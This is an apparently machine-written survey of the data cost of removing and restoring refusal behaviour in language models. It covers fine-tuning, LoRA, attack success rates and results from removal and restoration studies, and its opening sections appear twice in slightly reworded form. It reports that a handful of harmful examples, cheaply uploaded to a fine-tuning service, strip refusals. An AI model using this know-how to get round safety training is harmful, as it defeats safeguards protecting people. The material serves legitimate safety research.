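# The data cost of removing and restoring safety behaviour in language models

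## Safety training and openly released models

Large language models are programs that generate text. The companies that build them train them to refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions or for a script that breaks into someone's email. Safety behaviour is how a model handles harmful requests as a result of this training, chiefly by refusing them. A model generates refusals using the same billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) as all its other text, so anyone who can retrain the weights can change how it handles harmful requests.

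It became widely known in 2023 that a little retraining can undo refusal in a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to report this. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several other early experiments, some on models with public weights and some on OpenAI's commercial models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

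Removal is training, or any other modification, after which a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Restoration is training that brings the refusals back. Removal may take fewer examples, tokens and training steps than restoration, which would matter to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Whether it does, and what that implies for the company, depends on how models learn to refuse, how researchers measure refusal, and who holds the weights.

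### From raw text to refusal

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. They adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token, which is a word or part of a word. This objective has nothing to do with refusal. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out, in relation to OpenAI's GPT-3, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, a model that has only been pretrained continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which might be an answer or more questions of the same kind.

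The developer then turns to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable given that prompt. In symbols, for examples with prompts $x_i$ and answers $a_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid x_i).$$

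To train safety behaviour, developers use a harmful request as $x_i$ and a refusal or other safe reply as $a_i$. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's developers gathered adversarial prompts, wrote safe demonstrations for them and added these to the general fine-tuning set. Some developers now use example answers that include reasoning about the request before refusing or complying. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares this variant with plain imitation. The same procedure trains compliance if $a_i$ is a compliant answer instead.

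In preference training, each example contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues used a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank the model's answers, a second network called a reward model is fitted to those rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

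## Safety training and openly released models

Large language models are programs that generate text. The companies that build them train them to refuse harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions or for a script that breaks into someone's email. The way a model handles such requests after this training, chiefly by refusing them, is called its safety behaviour. A model generates refusals using the same billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) as the rest of its text, so anyone who can retrain the weights can change its safety behaviour.

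In 2023, it became widely known that retraining can undo refusal in a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was one of the papers that reported this. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other early experiments, some on models with public weights and some on OpenAI's commercial models.

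Removal is any modification, including training, after which a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. Restoration is training that brings the refusals back. Whether removal takes fewer examples, tokens and training steps than restoration depends on how refusal gets into a model, how researchers measure it, and who holds the weights. If removal does take fewer, the same factors affect what that means for a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

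### From raw text to refusal

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. They adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This objective does not address refusal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3, notes that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Given a request for bomb-making instructions, a purely pretrained model continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which might be with an answer or with more questions of the same kind.

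The developer then turns to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable given that prompt. For prompts $x_i$ and answers $a_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i -\log p(a_i \mid x_i).$$

For safety behaviour, $x_i$ is a harmful request and $a_i$ is a refusal or some other safe reply. *Llama 2* (2023) describes gathering adversarial prompts and safe demonstrations and adding them to the general fine-tuning set. The example answer can also reason about the request before refusing or complying, a variant that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares with plain imitation. The formula is the same whatever the answer contains, so replacing the refusals with compliant answers trains the model to comply.

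Preference training uses examples that each contain a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues used a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank the model's answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. For Llama 2, Meta trained a separate reward model just for safety. It also had the model answer prompts that began with a safety instruction, then fine-tuned it on those safer answers with the instruction removed, so that the model would stay cautious without it.

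RLHF is laborious, and many developers now use a shortcut that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). It dispenses with the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. For a prompt $x$ with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, the loss to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

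Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, and the pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the most effect on the weights. In a safety pair the refusal is usually the better answer. For a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the developer can label the helpful answer as better, which guards against refusing such requests (over-refusal).

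Few companies publish how much of their models' training concerns safety, but the Allen Institute for AI documents its Olmo 3 models completely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that building the base of the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Everything afterwards took about nine days. For the version that reasons step by step, safety prompts made up roughly 86,000 of the 2.25 million prompts in the supervised stage, or just under 4%, and about 11,900 of the 200,000 in the preference stage. A third stage, reinforcement learning, drew its prompts from mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

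Those counts are for installation, the first training of safety behaviour into a model that lacks it. The developers may have used far more examples than they needed. The labour behind each example also varies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for the 2022 work, whereas Olmo's developers used another company's model, DeepSeek R1, to generate the supervised answers to their safety prompts.

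### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Either kind of fine-tuning can update every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning. This takes a lot of memory for a large model, because the training software must keep several working numbers for each weight it adjusts. The result is a new set of weights as big as the original.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

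$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, the rank, can be tiny. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers; at rank 4, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 98,000. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that stores the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email or two, though it is useless without the original model.

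LoRA restricts which changes to the weights are possible, but not the choice of data or loss. A developer can use it to install safety behaviour, as in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), which describes DPO training of the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 through LoRA. Someone else can use LoRA to remove that behaviour.

The add-on is also reversible, since its owner can merge $BA$ into the weights and later subtract it to recover $W_0$. More generally, anyone who has kept the original weights can undo the removal of safety behaviour by reloading them, which takes no training data. Restoring the behaviour by training matters when the original weights are gone, or when later fine-tuning added something worth keeping, such as skill at a company's own tasks.

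### Scoring refusal

To find out whether a model still refuses, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests and have a judge mark each answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\text{answer}_i),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 otherwise. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts worded to trick a model into complying. When the attack is retraining, the researchers can ask the harmful questions in plain words.

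The sets of harmful requests used to test models are small. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which come with images. Souly, Lu and colleagues assembled 313 prompts for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and Qi and colleagues wrote 330 across 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit.

Most of the trouble in measuring attack success comes from the judge, the method used to decide whether an attack worked. The crudest judge is a program that looks for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. Other judges include classifiers, which are models trained to label text as harmful or safe, and LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models given grading instructions. Some studies use human readers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on which these judges may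 disagree. A model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. Phrase matching counts that answer as a successful attack, but a human reader might well see no harm in it.

Wan and colleagues also ran eight automated judges on the same set of answers from two models under one jailbreak. Their human annotator counted 4.2% of one model's answers and 5.0% of the other's as successes, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For an LLM judge that graded answers from 1 to 5, the attack success rate also depended on the cutoff. It was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only 5s counted. Qi and colleagues count only 5s in their "harmfulness rate" and also report an average score.

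Studies disagree about how reliable LLM judges are. Souly and colleagues found that their judge's scores were close to human ratings, with an average error of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for phrase matching. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested LLM judges against 6,442 human-verified samples, across varied attacks and models, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. A judge that works well on one set of answers can evidently fail on another, so a difference of a few points between two studies with different judges means very little. Large differences are more reliable. When Wan and colleagues compared two attacks using eight judges, the same attack succeeded far more often under all eight, although the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

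An ASR can also hide a broken model. Retraining might damage a model so that it stops refusing and produces nonsense, which a phrase matcher would score as complete success. Souly and colleagues therefore grade each answer on willingness and usefulness together:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content. A model that refuses everything therefore gets the best possible attack success rate, zero. To detect this failure, researchers also count refusals on a set of harmless prompts, as *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* does for Gemma 4.

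### Who can change a model, and who can repair it

When a company serves its own model, the weights stay on its computers, and customers only send and receive text. They can try jailbreaks, but only the company can change the weights. It can also filter what goes in and comes out, watch for misuse and close accounts. If the model turns out to be faulty, the company can fix or replace it for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for every customer, whether or not they wanted it.

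Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, and the company trains a private copy of its model that the customer can use without seeing the weights. In OpenAI's 2023 service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Qi and colleagues, customers supplied the examples and chose the number of passes through the data, and OpenAI controlled everything else. A company running such a service can inspect the upload, test whether the finished copy refuses harmful requests, and retrain or withdraw it. A customer who wants to remove safety behaviour has to get a dataset past those checks, but can restore the behaviour by submitting more data or returning to the standard model.

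Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run the model and retrain it. They can choose the data and the method, make as many attempts as they like, and do all of this without telling anyone. They can also switch off any filter the developer shipped with the model, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote.

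Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can restore safety behaviour in that copy, and many holders would want to. Public hubs such as Hugging Face offer thousands of fine-tuned variants, and organisations may adopt one without repeating the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines this risk and proposes a patch that needs no training. The amount of data needed for restoration matters in practice to such organisations. But someone who removed refusal on purpose has no reason to apply the patch, however easy it is to use, and any assessment of the argument that easy removal favours attackers of open models has to take this into account.

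## What counts as the cost of removing or restoring safety

The data cost of a change in safety behaviour is the smallest number of training examples that moves the attack success rate past a stated threshold while keeping general ability above a stated minimum. Papers on fine-tuning often lead with a single number, such as ten examples to remove refusal or one example to restore it. These numbers are hard to compare unless the researchers started from similar models and required a similar amount of change.

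Let $f(M,n)$ be the model that results from training $M$ on $n$ examples with a fixed method, and let $U$ be a model's score on a test of general ability. Removal starts from a model $M_{\text{safe}}$ that refuses harmful requests, and has to push the attack success rate up:

$$n_{\text{removal}} = \min\{\,n : \mathrm{ASR}(f(M_{\text{safe}},n)) \ge \tau_{\text{high}},\; U(f(M_{\text{safe}},n)) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(M_{\text{safe}})\,\}.$$

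Here $\tau_{\text{high}}$ is the threshold, perhaps 50%, and $\delta$ is the share of general ability that training may destroy, perhaps 10%. Restoration starts from a model $M_{\text{lost}}$ that used to refuse, and has to bring the rate down to a low threshold:

$$n_{\text{restoration}} = \min\{\,n : \mathrm{ASR}(f(M_{\text{lost}},n)) \le \tau_{\text{low}},\; U(f(M_{\text{lost}},n)) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(M_{\text{lost}})\,\}.$$

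Installation has the same form, but starts from a model $M_0$ that never had safety training:

$$n_{\text{installation}} = \min\{\,n : \mathrm{ASR}(f(M_0,n)) \le \tau_{\text{low}},\; U(f(M_0,n)) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(M_0)\,\}.$$

For restoration and installation, a careful study also sets a limit on over-refusal.

### How the threshold, the floor and the method change the number

The 10% figure for lost ability has a precedent in *TamperBench*. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models and counted an attack only if the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that condition and selected only for compliance, full fine-tuning cut the MMLU-Pro score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%, a loss that attack success rate alone doesn't measure.

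The floor can decide whether a removal counts. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave extra safety training to two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions and answers. Full fine-tuning on 100 of these examples raised one Llama model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 63.1 to 47.2, a loss of about 25%. With a 50% threshold for attack success and no floor, the data cost of removal is therefore at most 100 examples, but with a 10% floor this run doesn't count as a removal. LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples did not lower the MMLU score, but the attack success rate reached only 11.0%, and only 31.2% after 5,000 examples, so the data cost with LoRA is more than 5,000 examples. The Qwen model given the same safety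 data met both the threshold and the floor after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, with an attack success rate of 67.5% and an MMLU loss of about 7%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found an even wider spread between methods when they trained Google's Gemma 2 on the same 390 harmful questions. The model gave unsafe answers 9% of the time after LoRA, 51% after full fine-tuning and 80% after ORPO, a preference method that also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to 53% of their test questions before they trained it, so at a 50% threshold, removing its safety takes no training data.

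Results for ordinary data are no more consistent. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), which uses a different procedure from that of Guo and colleagues, reports that 100 to 200 ordinary examples have a negligible effect.

### Examples, passes, tokens and hours

Counting examples is convenient but imprecise, because their length varies. Among the preference datasets that *Llama 2* compares, average example length ranges from about 120 to about 800 tokens, so two datasets with the same number of examples can differ more than sixfold in the amount of text.

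Training also usually makes several passes over the same examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusal with ten passes over one example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They picked it from 256 candidates by comparing the retrained model's behaviour with that of the original safe model. The search would add a good deal of work if everyone had to repeat it, but the same example worked on all their open-weight models, so others can reuse it.

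Computing time depends heavily on the method. Zhang, He and colleagues compared several ways of repairing a Llama 2 model that had lost some of its refusals through fine-tuning on a database task. Two brought the attack success rate back to 0%. One added 2.45 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to the ordinary fine-tuning, and the other, which used a single example, added 0.02 hours, a little over a minute.

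A small dataset can still require a lot of computation. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used 30 unique prompts to make a small reasoning model safer. In each round they made 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers, and moved the weights towards the changes that had scored well. If every copy answers every prompt, a large commercial model has to grade 900 answers a round. The method computes no gradients, so its computation can't be measured in gradient steps (updates to the weights, each usually based on a small batch of examples).

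Money is the easiest unit to grasp, but it depends on what the provider charges. The 2023 experiment in which ten harmful examples removed refusal from a commercial model cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to Zhang, He and colleagues. That price excludes the work of writing the examples. For their 390 questions, Zhang, Li and colleagues used jailbreaks to get harmful answers from ChatGPT, then chose one answer per question by hand. Guo and colleagues had much less work to do because they took harmful prompts from a public dataset, had GPT-4o write the refusals, and used ready-made ordinary examples from public collections.

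### A worked example: 10,000, 100 and 10

Guo and colleagues both removed and restored safety in the same model, so their experiments are a good test of the definition. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1. Attack success rates are measured on the harmful prompts from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and gradient steps are calculated from the reported batch sizes and numbers of passes.

| Training | Unique examples | Passes | Gradient steps | ASR before | ASR after |
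|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding safety data, large set | 10,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 6.2% | 0% |
| Adding safety data, small set | 256 | 5 | 65 | 6.2% | 0% |
| Removal with ordinary data, after the large set | 100 | 5 | 25 | 0% | 59.6% |
| Restoration with safety data | 10 | 5 | 10 | 59.6% | 0% |

The ratios between the figures for installing safety behaviour (10,000), removing it (100) and restoring it (10) don't compare the minimum amounts of data needed. They therefore don't show that installation needs at least 100 times as much data as removal, or that restoration needs only a tenth as much as removal.

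Guo and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to refuse, and which answered only 6.2% of the harmful prompts, so their 10,000 safety examples don't measure the cost of creating refusal from scratch. Training on 256 examples reduced that rate to zero, just as training on 10,000 did. Using the smaller set lowers the ratio of safety examples to removal examples from 100 to about 2.6, and 256 was the smallest set they tried. The larger set did make the model somewhat more resistant to removal. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the attack success rate was 59.6% for the model trained on 10,000 safety examples and 85.7% for the model trained on 256.

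The result also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the prompt set by Souly and colleagues, the starting model had an attack success rate of about 55%. Training on the 10,000 safety examples lowered it to 9.5%, and training on 100 ordinary examples then raised it to 53%, undoing about 95% of the improvement. On the other test, the safety training had little to improve, and the ordinary data left the model far worse than Meta's original.

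The smallest number of examples Guo and colleagues tried for removing safety behaviour was 100, so the true minimum may be lower. They also used harmless data, whereas someone who wants to remove refusal can choose harmful examples.

Restoration took 10 gradient steps, against 25 for removal. This gap is smaller than the gap in examples because restoration used smaller batches. Its learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was also a fifth as large. The bigger difficulty is that restoring safety may not restore general ability. When Guo and colleagues removed refusal with 5,000 ordinary examples instead of 100, 50 safety examples restored it. But removal had cut the Llama model's MMLU score from 63.1 to 27.6, close to the 25 expected from guessing, and restoration raised it only to 28.1. That result passes an MMLU floor set relative to the damaged model but fails badly against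 one set relative to the original. The formula above uses the damaged model because restoration should not have to repair everything that went wrong earlier, but a company that wants its old model back will care about the comparison with the original.

### What developers used to train released models

The closest public figure for installing safety behaviour is the amount of data a developer used. For Llama 2, Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons between pairs of answers and 27,540 written examples for supervised fine-tuning. At about 800 tokens each, the comparisons total more than a billion tokens.

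More recent open models have smaller preference sets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives 272,898 preference pairs for Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Llama 3.1. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 259,922 pairs and 2,152,112 supervised examples for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. The Olmo 3 counts leave out the reasoning model's supervised data, although Ettinger and colleagues started this version from the reasoning model after its supervised stage.

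Meta's 1.4 million comparisons outnumber the ten examples in the 2023 removal experiment by about 140,000 to 1, but most of the comparisons have little to do with refusal. They cover helpfulness as well as safety, and only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe preferred answer with an unsafe one. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Meta was also trying to build the best model it could, and had no reason to look for the smallest dataset that would work.

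Safety measurements at each stage of training give a better idea of which data mattered. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. After pretraining alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, so safety training did not start from a rate of 100%, although some of the other answers were probably useless rather than cautious. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0%. The preference stage then raised it, and the finished model ended at 3.9%. On this evidence, the 260,000 preference pairs should not be counted as data needed to make the model safe.

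### Working once and working reliably

The formula assumes that the same $n$ always gives the same result, but the order of the examples and other random choices can decide whether a run succeeds. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two methods meant to make removal harder. For one of them, they repeated the attack five times with the original model, data, settings and code, but shuffled the training examples. Changing the random seed was enough to make the defence fail. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for one small Llama model with no special defence, using the same data and settings with five different seeds. A threshold of 0.8 would count only some of those runs as removal.

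A cost that allows for chance needs a required success rate $q$:

$$n_q = \min\{\,n : \Pr(\text{a run with } n \text{ examples meets the threshold and the floor}) \ge q\,\}.$$

The right $q$ depends on who is training. Someone removing refusal from an open-weight model can run the training repeatedly, test each copy and keep the best. If one run in five succeeds, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, using the same examples but ten times the computing. The smallest number of examples that has ever worked is therefore informative for deliberate removal, provided the failed runs are also counted. A company restoring refusal can also retry, but it has to rely on its test prompts to represent all the harmful requests its users might send, so it needs a method that works nearly every time. The smallest number that has ever worked is also not enough for estimating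 how likely ordinary fine-tuning is to damage a model by accident.

### Comparing the two directions fairly

Zhang, Li and colleagues train models both to remove safety behaviour and to restore it, but their results don't give a ratio between the amounts of data needed, because they never vary the size of any restoration set. For removal, they vary the dataset from 13 to 390 examples, and with LoRA, 13 are enough for a large rise in unsafe answers in three of four models. For restoration, their main experiments use fixed sets of 500 and 950 examples. The appendices add a third set, which is the 390 removal examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

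The paper gives evidence about which training methods suit removing and restoring safety, but not about the ratio between the minimum amounts of data each requires. Dividing 950 by 13 gives a ratio of 73, but 950 examples cannot be the minimum for restoration, because the swapped set of 390 restored safety better. The experiments also don't show whether 13 well-chosen examples would have been enough.

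A comparison that could support one would follow these rules:

1. Use the same model, harmful prompts and judge throughout, and require restoration to bring the attack success rate back to where it stood before removal.
2. Try several dataset sizes in each direction, including one too small to work. If 50 examples fail and 100 succeed, the cost lies between them. If 100 is the smallest size tried, the result is only an upper limit.
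3. Set the same limit on lost ability in both directions, state which model it refers to, and check for over-refusal.
4. Search equally hard for good settings. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, and a removal tuned that thoroughly would have an unfair advantage over a restoration run on default settings.
5. Repeat each run with new seeds and new samples of data, and report how many succeed. When Guo and colleagues replaced 100 random ordinary examples with 100 chosen to conflict least with safety, the attack success rate of the model with 256 safety examples fell from 83.0% to 54.2%.
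6. Report passes, tokens and computing time next to the number of examples, and say who or what wrote the examples and how many candidates the researchers rejected.

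## How much data removes safety behaviour

Few removal experiments meet all of these conditions, but several report dataset size, attack success and general ability for the same model. The results depend heavily on whether the training examples are harmful, meaning that they pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Training on ten to a hundred harmful examples has removed most refusals from several models. Training on a hundred ordinary examples did the same in some experiments but had almost no effect in others.

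### Harmful examples

In the best-known study, from 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then tested the models on prompts that did not overlap with the training data. The table shows the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
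|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the matching run on Llama 2 took five gradient steps. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop the GPT-3.5 experiments. The researchers told OpenAI about the experiments before publishing.

Ten was the smallest number of examples tested, so it is only an upper limit on the number needed. More data made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 only just reached 50% with ten examples, and levelled off at about 80% between 10 and 50 examples. Ten examples are therefore enough for both models at a threshold of 50%, but only for GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75%.

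Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, measured both attack success and general ability for the same Llama 2 model. They trained it separately on four datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and averaged the results over three runs. Two of the datasets were public collections of 100 harmful examples each, and the other two were subsets of ten examples, one from each collection. Before this training, the model had an attack success rate of 2%, or one of the 50 answers in the test, and an average accuracy of 68.5% on three tests of general ability.

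| Training data | ASR, full fine-tuning | Accuracy change | ASR, LoRA | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, 10 examples | 34.0% | −7.0 points | 8.0% | −1.9 points |
| First collection, 100 examples | 61.3% | −2.1 points | 75.3% | −2.3 points |
| Second collection, 10 examples | 43.3% | −3.7 points | 90.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second collection, 100 examples | 87.3% | −1.1 points | 88.0% | −0.3 points |

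Only one of the four combinations passed a 50% threshold with ten examples, while all four passed with 100. The runs with 100 examples lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points, or about 3% of the original score. The largest drop, 7 points, came from a run with ten examples. Ten harmful examples can therefore be enough for this model, but being fairly sure of the result takes closer to 100.

Results also depend more on chance when the dataset is small. Gong and colleagues assembled another set of ten examples from the first collection, and LoRA training on it gave an average attack success rate of 49%. The standard deviation across the three runs was 22 points, so some runs must have landed well above the threshold and others well below it. In general, they found that larger datasets worked under a wider range of training settings, so an attacker needs less trial and error.

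The other two models had less safety behaviour to lose. Mistral 7B already answered 64% of the harmful questions before any training, and ten examples raised this to about 90% with every set and method tested. Beaver, a research model whose only safety training was RLHF, went from 40% to between 48% and 80%. Neither model lost more than a point of accuracy in these runs, and Beaver gained slightly.

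Another experiment from 2023 has replicated less well. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but encouraged obedience. In the runs with the largest effect, training on these raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. When Gong and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the same ten examples, its attack success rate reached only 14% with full fine-tuning and 39% with LoRA. Beaver's rate fell after training on them. The most likely reason for the difference is that Qi and colleagues tested with the same accompanying instructions they had used in training, while Gong and colleagues normally tested without any. The ten examples may have taught Llama 2 to comply mainly when those instructions were present.

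The April 2026 experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues used somewhat newer models: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, a later version of Mistral 7B, and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. All have between 7 and 9 billion weights. The test was also much larger, at 1,900 harmful questions, and three automated judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was unsafe. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 13 harmful examples caused a large rise in unsafe answers from every model except Gemma 2. The paper's abstract lists only Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 as compromised by the 13 examples, perhaps because Mistral refused so little to begin with.

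Extra data soon stopped helping. The LoRA results were stable from 65 examples onwards, and all six methods in this comparison levelled off before 390. Two of the six had little effect with any amount of data. Gemma 2 resisted most methods even with all 390 examples. A count obtained on Llama 3.1 may therefore not apply to another model of similar size, even with identical data.

The LoRA results are less impressive because the training also reduced general ability. On an average of four tests, training on the harmful data with LoRA lowered Llama 3.1's score from 76.4 to 67.7 and GLM-4's from 78.2 to 69.5. Both lost slightly more than 11%, so neither run would count as a removal under a 10% limit. Mistral lost about 6%. Zhang, Li and colleagues traced the losses to a slight decline in following instructions, which can lower a model's score on questions it could otherwise answer. Several of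 the other methods left the scores almost unchanged. These scores come from the main experiments, and training on only 13 examples may well have reduced general ability less.

An attacker who tunes the training can usually avoid such losses. Hossain and colleagues looked for the worst outcome among nine kinds of attack on each of 21 models, counting only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. None of the models had more than about 8 billion weights. Every model, including five with extra protection against this sort of attack, ended above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. MMLU-Pro seems a reasonable stand-in for general ability, because when its score fell by 10% or more, the score on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Because the experiments were designed to find the most damaging attack, they don't show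 how few examples would have been enough.

### Ordinary examples

A company may fine-tune a model on benign data with no wish to change how it handles harmful requests. Qi and colleagues also tested this kind of fine-tuning, training their two models for one pass over Alpaca and over Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. The harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. These increases were substantial, but much smaller than those caused by ten harmful examples in the same models. Safety consistently worsened more in some categories, such as malware and fraud, than in others, so a modest average could hide a serious failure in one area.

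In September 2026, Guo and colleagues found much larger effects from much less data. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both with extra safety training and as Meta and Alibaba released them, which are the versions a company would download. They fine-tuned the models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, using full fine-tuning, LoRA and a third method meant to limit the damage, and averaged the results over two random seeds. The table gives the results for the released versions after training on Alpaca.

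| Model | Method | Examples | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 100 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full | 5,000 | 6.2% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 100 | 6.2% | 2.4% | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 5,000 | 6.2% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 65.3 |
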